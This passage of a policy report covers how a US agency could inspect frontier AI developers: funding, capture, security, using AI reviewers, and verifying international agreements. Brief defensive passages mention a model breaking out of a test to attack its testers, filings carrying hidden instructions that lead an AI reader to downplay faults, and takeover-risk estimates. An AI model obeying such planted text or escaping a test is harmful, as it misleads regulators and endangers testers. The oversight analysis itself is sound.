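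If a fifth of the 150 staff leave each year and replacing each one takes nine months, about 22 posts will be vacant at any time. The agency should recruit continuously and start security checks before a post becomes free.

### Scarce skills and computing

The Commission's call for applicants lists ten kinds of technology specialist. People who have trained a frontier model are probably the hardest to hire, because almost all of them work for a few companies. Experts in protecting model weights and researchers who can examine a model's internal workings are also scarce. Good interviewers and accountants are easier to find, and much of the work on takeover by people needs their skills rather than machine learning.

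In July AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Cheap tests can make a model look weaker than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network cost a median of $168, so a limit of $100 per attack would have stopped at least half of them before they succeeded.

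If the agency tested 20 models a year with 1,000 runs each, at $168 a run, it would spend about $3.4 million. It would also need its own machines to study published models and analyse confidential records. Renting 1,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 million. These two expenses would raise the annual budget to about $81 million, close to AISI's. Developers should provide the computing for tests on their own premises.

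### Who should pay

If the five developers shared the $60 million staff bill equally, each would pay $12 million a year, or about $16 million including computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $12 million on computing and infrastructure in less than three hours, on average.

Fees also protect the agency from gaps in public funding. The US federal government shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025 because Congress had not passed spending bills, and an agency that depended on those bills might have had to send inspectors home. However, an agency that raises its own money is less accountable to elected politicians.

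The greater danger, as with an industry-funded body, is dependence on a few payers. The Office of Thrift Supervision got 12% to 15% of its income from Washington Mutual, a savings bank it regulated. If five companies funded an agency equally, each would supply a larger share, 20%. A Senate investigation found that the regulator identified serious problems at the bank for years but failed to make it fix them. The bank collapsed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the regulator.

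Congress can make the agency's income less dependent on keeping companies happy by writing the fee formula into law. Spending on AI development would be a better base for the fee than profit, because a fast-growing AI developer can lose money for years. The EU's online platform law caps each company's supervision fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A reserve worth six months of the agency's costs would cover the gap if a developer went bankrupt or refused to pay.

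Even secure funding can't protect an agency from its own leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that he would not request the next payment.

### Capture by money and by shared outlook

Companies can capture a regulator by influencing its officials with money, most often through the prospect of a well-paid job. Officials can also start to see problems as a company does, because they spend their days with its staff and admire them. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It requires no corruption, and the officials may not notice it.

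The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes regulators more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks hired them for their knowledge of the rules rather than to reward leniency.

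In AI, the same small group of people moves between policy work, government and industry. Singer and colleagues list 18 writers and advisers in their November 2026 report on California's law and note that six have changed jobs. Tino Cuéllar, one of the three who proposed a national registry in 2023, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who argued for regulating companies instead of models, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. Two others went to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one to a research institute.

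The list shows how hard it would be to staff an agency entirely with people who have no ties to the industry. Some of AISI's senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and AISI would have less expertise without them. The list doesn't include anyone's reasons for moving, and a change of employer is not evidence of bias.

### Do the remedies work?

Wills warns that supervisors may become too deferential, particularly when companies pay far more than the government. In his full paper, he recommends moving supervisors between companies at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. He also suggests examining the same issue at several companies, moving work off company premises, and having outsiders review the supervisors. His other ideas include overlapping agencies, staff with varied views, and an official whose job is to argue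 the other side.

When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 2019, the OCC already rotated the lead examiners at large banks. GAO still found that the OCC could do more to prevent capture, and that there were weaknesses in how it documented examinations. Without good records, a reviewer can't tell whether an examiner dropped a finding because the evidence was weak or because the bank complained. An AI agency should therefore keep every draft finding and record the reason for each change.

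Five years may also be too slow. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. One person he interviewed said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. An agency could move four people out of each 20-person team every year, so that the team always had some newcomers while most members still knew the company.

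The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. One inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. A manager told investigators that almost all of his inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

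A waiting period would have made that job offer less tempting, but rotating inspectors among oil companies would not have changed where they grew up. The same problem could arise if most AI inspectors had worked at two or three San Francisco companies, so the agency should also recruit from aviation, nuclear power, banking and intelligence.

Most of the gifts dated from before 2007, and investigators did not show that they caused the disaster. The service also had failings besides capture. It collected billions of dollars in oil revenue, which gave it a reason to keep companies drilling, and the presidential commission on the spill found that it lacked the money and expertise to regulate deepwater wells. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or roughly 55 facilities each, so even an honest inspector would have missed a great deal.

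Waiting periods before staff can join the companies they oversaw can make hiring harder. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait one year before working for a bank they supervised. A longer ban would discourage engineers who expect to return to industry, unless the agency paid them while they waited. If ten people a year left jobs with access to developers' most sensitive secrets, paying each $250,000 a year for two years would cost $5 million annually. The agency could afford this for that group, and staff who had seen only quarterly filings would not need a paid waiting period.

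Staff should also sell any shares in AI, chip and cloud companies before they start. An examiner who learns that a model has failed a safety test knows something that could move a company's share price.

### The agency as a target

Spies would want the secrets an agency holds about all five developers, including unreleased test results, security weaknesses and the names of the staff who control the strongest models. Developers would want to see the agency's test questions.

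In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that hackers had gained access to its officials' emails, which included sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The hackers had been reading the emails since 2023, according to press reports. Some large banks then reduced the information they shared with the OCC electronically, which made them harder to supervise.

The agency should first protect itself by collecting less data. It doesn't need copies of weights and training records if inspectors examine them on the developer's premises. It should keep each company's files separately and give access only to the team that inspects that company, so that a thief who steals one examiner's password can't read all five companies' files. Members of the shared technical group would be a weak point because they work on every developer, so they should need a colleague's approval to open a file.

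The agency should keep test questions and unpublished vulnerabilities on a network with no internet connection. The machines that run tests should also have no link to its office network, since a model that breaks out of a test could attack the people testing it. Having the strongest available models attack a copy of the agency's own network costs $168 a run, so it can afford to do this every month. If the agency is breached, it should have to warn the affected companies within 72 hours, the deadline New York sets for developers to report incidents.

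### Using AI to supervise AI

The agency can use AI to search developers' logs, compare filings and write new tests. But the best models come from the companies it supervises, so using them would make the agency dependent on those companies in several ways.

A company could withdraw a model the agency uses or raise its price. The agency could also disable its tools by issuing an order that restricts the model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with the government's restrictions, an inspectorate that used either model would have lost it too. If an examiner sends confidential questions to a company's servers, the company may learn what the agency suspects.

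The agency should therefore keep an open-weight model running on its own computers, even if it is weaker than the best commercial ones. For harder work, it could use models from two rival developers, under contracts that let it run them on government computers. It should not rely solely on a developer's own model to assess that developer.

Two models may still miss the same faults. Suppose officials hide 100 known faults in a set of records, and each model misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model will catch about 16 of the 20 faults the first missed. If 15 of the faults they miss are the same, it will catch only five.

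A filing could also contain text designed to mislead an AI reader, such as a hidden instruction to describe a serious fault as minor. A person would have to read a random sample of the filings that the AI had cleared. If an official reads 50 out of 1,000 and finds two with serious problems, about 40 of the 1,000 probably have them. The agency should then have people read the rest. A person should also sign every finding that could lead to an order.

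### Judging a secretive agency from outside

Most of the agency's findings would be confidential, so the public could not easily tell whether it was doing its job. The number of fines or inspections would be a poor measure, because an agency can increase either by pursuing trivial faults. The following measures would be more useful.

| What to publish | A worrying result |
|---|---|
| Which serious incidents the agency knew about before journalists did | It knew about two of the ten that became public |
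| Technical posts empty for more than six months | A quarter of the total |
| Where departing examiners go | Most join one supervised company |
| How many findings officials weaken after meeting the company | Half, with no new evidence |
| Results of outside attacks on the agency's network | The attackers reach a developer's files |
| Forecasts of what models will be able to do | Models repeatedly do much better than expected |

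The agency can't publish its forecasts immediately if they reveal unreleased models. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the forecasts and release the full text two years later. Anyone could then check the text against the hash to confirm that officials had not changed it.

With only five developers, even totals can reveal a company's secrets. If the agency announced that one company had failed a security test, employees, investors and spies would try to work out which. The agency could wait a year to publish such details, but it should tell Congress at once. GAO staff with security clearances could check the published figures against a sample of the confidential records behind them, and choose that sample themselves.

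A year without a halt could mean that developers had behaved well or that inspectors had missed something. To test the inspectors, GAO could arrange for a developer to plant five harmless but realistic faults in its records without telling them. If the inspectors found only one, the public would have reason to doubt the agency's other findings of safety. GAO could publish the result without revealing anything about a real model.

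## Detecting AGI projects in other countries

A national agency cannot enforce its subpoenas and warrants abroad. Officials can still learn a fair amount about a foreign developer without its government's help, but mostly about what it sells, publishes or imports. To find out what the developer does with an unreleased model, they need good intelligence or an agreement that lets inspectors in.

### What officials can learn without consent

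A government can make foreign developers answer questions as a condition of selling to its citizens, as the European Union does. This works only on companies that want to sell there. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

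Published weights are more informative than most companies' answers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and source code. Foreign testers can run these models on their own machines, stop them refusing requests, and retrain them to bring out hidden abilities. Technical reports can also disclose how much computing a model took. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gave about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training, excluding earlier experiments.

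Among models the public can use, Chinese ones trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own researchers could be further ahead than it appears, as some American companies are. Chinese companies may also publish fewer models. In July 2026 Chinese regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

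Customs records can reveal chip imports, as they did in the Megaspeed affair, but they miss chips that a country makes for itself. Satellites can find large data centres but can't show what the chips compute. Intelligence agencies can try to fill these gaps by intercepting messages and recruiting insiders, but their assessments can be wrong. They badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, and in 2002 they mistook aluminium tubes for evidence of a programme that no longer existed.

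### How nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's leaders took as their model in 2023, was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to let the IAEA check their nuclear material.

The basic method is bookkeeping. Each plant keeps a ledger of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure what is there and calculate the "material unaccounted for":

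opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A result close to zero means that the books match the measurements. The IAEA bases its targets on how much material could make a bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. At a large plant, measurement error alone can hide the loss of that much. If a factory handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on the plant's design and on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a store between visits.

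### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The inspectors found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site.

The inspectors went to agreed points in declared facilities and checked each facility against its own records. They did not ask whether the country as a whole was hiding something. This was partly habit, since their legal authority arguably allowed them to do more.

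Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader rights. According to Hirsch (2004), a study in the *Nonproliferation Review*, the programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. Pre-war estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, there had been years of press speculation but "no hard information". National governments held what little else was known, and inspectors received edited versions of it only after the war.

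An AI inspectorate could repeat this mistake by carefully checking every registered cluster and reporting that it found no problems. It should publish separate conclusions on whether the declared chips are where they should be and whether it has looked for undeclared chips and found none.

### What the 1997 protocol added

The IAEA began a review, Programme 93+2, to find ways to detect undeclared nuclear work. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, the agency could adopt some of them at once but needed new legal authority for others. The review led to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in May 1997.

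A country that accepts the protocol has to declare its fuel-cycle research, its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and its production and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They may wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. In 2003 such particles revealed enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, although Iran had renovated the building before letting inspectors take samples.

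The protocol also lets a country protect commercial secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. *IAEA safeguards additional protocol*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), suggests expanding the reports to include export denials, which are sales that a supplier refused. This would be useful for AI as well, because three chip sellers in different countries could each turn away the same buyer without knowing about the other refusals.

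The protocol is voluntary. By December 2021, 138 countries had brought it into force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which also notes that enforcement is up to governments, not the IAEA. Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. At the end of 2020, the IAEA concluded for only 72 countries that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use (Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*). To reach that conclusion, it must find no sign that a country has diverted declared material or has undeclared material.

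### What carries over to AI

Inspectors can use bookkeeping to work out how many chips are missing. If a country starts the year with 400,000 advanced chips, acquires 150,000 and scraps 20,000, it should have 530,000. If inspectors find 525,000, then 5,000 are missing, slightly less than 1% of the expected total.

Whether 5,000 missing chips matter depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take about 19 months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but they could support a great deal of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and the missing chips would make 625 clusters of eight. However, some of the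 most valuable methods show their full benefit only in large experiments, which are easier to detect.

The ledger can't detect the theft of software. It shows a shortfall when someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

A computing cluster's purpose is also harder to judge than that of nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it in the wrong place is close to proof of a weapons program. A cluster can serve chatbot customers by day and train a forbidden model at night. Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can swab from the floor, but a training run leaves no such residue once its files are deleted, so inspectors need records made while the machines are running.

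*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a device that inspectors used under a 1987 US–Soviet treaty. It measured the neutrons coming from a missile to tell one type of missile from another without much disruption. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent, because no physical measurement shows in advance that a model will cause harm. The paper is right about predicting harm, but inspectors could still answer narrower questions, such as whether a cluster ran a large training job last month.

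The biggest difference between nuclear and AI inspections is political, because the two countries that most need inspecting for AI, the United States and China, are exempt from the IAEA's full inspections. Those apply to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its obligations, the board can report that country to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An AI agreement would therefore have to give each of them enough evidence to judge for itself whether the other is complying. Hassabis's proposed US-led body would be a poor inspector of China for the same reason.

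### Designs for verifying an agreement

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that there are workable ways to verify international AI agreements, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. It argues that research now could reduce the cost of later agreements and the security worries that come with inspection.

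One of the report's central ideas is a "digital perimeter" around a cluster. Equipment at the edge makes a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that goes in or out, so the operator can't alter the record afterwards. Inspectors could then have the operator repeat a random sample of the recorded jobs in a room that both countries control. If a repeated job gives a different result, the record is false. If 1% of a cluster's jobs were forbidden, a random sample of 300 would include at least one forbidden job about 95% of the time.

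Each country would worry that the other had tampered with the recording equipment. To address this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device on the line that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. So far the design is only schematic, and it would provide no information about undeclared data centres.

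The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from its governance team, would restrict research as well as chips, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. The agreement would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then move in stages to full restrictions. Member countries would use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against countries that did not join.

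MIRI's team thinks it is possible to monitor research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher's June 2026 successor to the draft lists 28 monitoring methods, from whistleblower rewards and interviews to software that reads a laboratory's code and reports only suspected violations. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

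He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research and a hidden project no longer needs human experts who might reveal it. On the other hand, far fewer people would object to constant surveillance of these systems than to surveillance of human researchers.

In the source material, judgements of readiness differ widely by method. The table also draws on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates ways of checking chips and data centres.

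| Method | What it could detect | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Projects that nobody declared | Straightforward to set up, according to Scher |
| Visits to data centres | Missing or extra chips | Usable now but labour-intensive, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| AI that reviews a laboratory's code | Forbidden research at a known company | Similar tools exist, but inspectors can't yet be sure that every review takes place |
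| Monitoring what chips compute | Forbidden training or experiments on declared chips | Needs substantial research and development |
| Proof of which data trained a model | Forbidden improvements in data | Early methods exist but are not ready to use |
| Continuous checks built to defeat active deception | A company or state that cheats skilfully | Not yet feasible, according to Brundage and colleagues |

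The methods that are ready now depend mainly on people, while those that aren't ready depend mainly on hardware. An agreement signed next year would therefore have to begin with declarations, visits, interviews and protected informants. It should also allow inspections at short notice, though countries may not use that right. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by setting a fixed number of surprise visits each year, so that asking for one would not amount to an accusation.

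A government that monitors researchers could also use the same interviews, code searches and monitoring software against dissidents or scientists it disliked, as Scher acknowledges. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less intrusive alternative, a treaty that would apply only to development above a computing threshold and would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause a project if they judged the risk unacceptable. The threshold would spare most researchers but miss the small experiments that MIRI worries about.

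Diplomats are still making general appeals. On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this would require common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign, so even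 full compliance would reveal little about the most important projects.

### What China already requires of its developers

China began regulating algorithms before most Western governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies three main sets of rules, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and finds that controlling information was a central aim. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Before offering a chatbot to the public, they must also pass a security assessment, which concentrates on the chatbot's output.

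China's regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed, so foreigners can see who is offering what. But the generative AI rules exempt research and products that the Chinese public can't use, so a model that only a company's own staff can use would not appear on the lists.

In April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures for ethics reviews of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Institutions mainly review their own research, and foreign officials have no right to see the results.

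On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. Until the final list takes effect, a company must register before it sells one of these technologies abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes it to foreign control, according to a notice from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026). The company must list the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and value on the registration form. Companies must also register exports already under way.

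Some of the criteria resemble those of a frontier AI law. According to a commentary in Shangyou News, *What is the "China AI ban" about?* (2026), they include training with more than 10^26 operations, having more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), and ranking among the world's top ten in ability. Models trained on data that China considers important to national security would face controls whatever their size. The commentary reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and then published models and licensed them abroad. It also says that offering a model to foreigners through an app or programming interface does not count as an export.

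The commerce ministry wants the controls partly for safety, to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026). AI that writes and mutates malicious code would be on the prohibited list. But publishing a model's weights would normally be approved automatically, which is in tension with the safety aim because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

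Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model with 10^27 operations and uses it only to do AI research. The laboratory has nothing to file with the internet regulator, because the public can't use the model, and nothing to register with the commerce ministry, because nothing leaves the country. China's government might well know about the project through its investors, its electricity supplier or the Communist Party's own channels, but it would not learn about it through these two sets of rules.

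The export criteria could still be a starting point for an agreement. They use the same threshold of 10^26 operations as New York's law and the American reporting order of 2023, so the two governments could exchange lists of the companies that have passed it without first arguing over a definition. Washington and Beijing agreed to begin discussions on AI after President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). A list of names would reveal few secrets, and each side could compare the other's list with its own intelligence.

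### Does inspection at home only help careless rivals?

Many opponents of domestic regulation argue that if inspectors delay American developers, a foreign laboratory with weaker safeguards may build AGI first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, acknowledge that a side that restrains itself alone could be at a strategic disadvantage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that countries may refuse to regulate their companies at all unless they can see rivals regulating theirs.

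The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the leading country is seven months (about 210 days) ahead and its developers build two generations of models a year. If all other work stopped in the meantime, a two-week examination of each generation would use up 28 days of the lead, while Amodei's 90-day wait would use up 180. Registration and routine supervision need not delay development, so the objection applies much more to long pauses than to inspection.

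Inspection can also protect America's lead. A rival that steals a finished model catches up immediately, and an agency that finds weak security at a laboratory may prevent the theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI survey, acknowledges that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strict chip controls and very strong security around model weights preserved that lead. Someone would still have to check that security. Slowing the leader may also slow its followers, because they learn from its published methods and train on its models' answers.

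The disagreement is over whether inspection would make the home developers safe enough to outweigh the careless rival's greater chance of building AGI first. Suppose that without inspection the rival has a 10% chance of winning, and that the chance of a takeover is 20% if the rival wins and 10% if the home developers do. The overall risk of a takeover is then 11%. If inspection halves the home developers' risk to 5% but doubles the rival's chance of winning to 20%, the overall risk falls to 8%. With these numbers, inspection reduces the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below 40%.

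The answer changes for someone who thinks a rival government with AGI would itself amount to a takeover. If every foreign victory counts as a catastrophe, the risk is 19% without inspection and 24% with it, and inspection helps only if it keeps the rival's chance of winning below about 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree about the technical dangers can still disagree about regulation, often because they disagree about how bad a foreign victory would be.

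Inspection at home also makes an international agreement easier to reach. A government that has never counted its own chips can't prove to anyone else how many it has, and many of the methods in MIRI's survey work equally well for domestic rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export checks to test tools that a later agreement would need. China still might not reciprocate, so the agency should start with measures that are worth having either way, such as registration, security inspections and incident reports, and tie any long pause to evidence that rivals are pausing too. It should waive that condition only when inspectors have specific reason to think a developer can't control its own model, since being first to build such a model would be no advantage.
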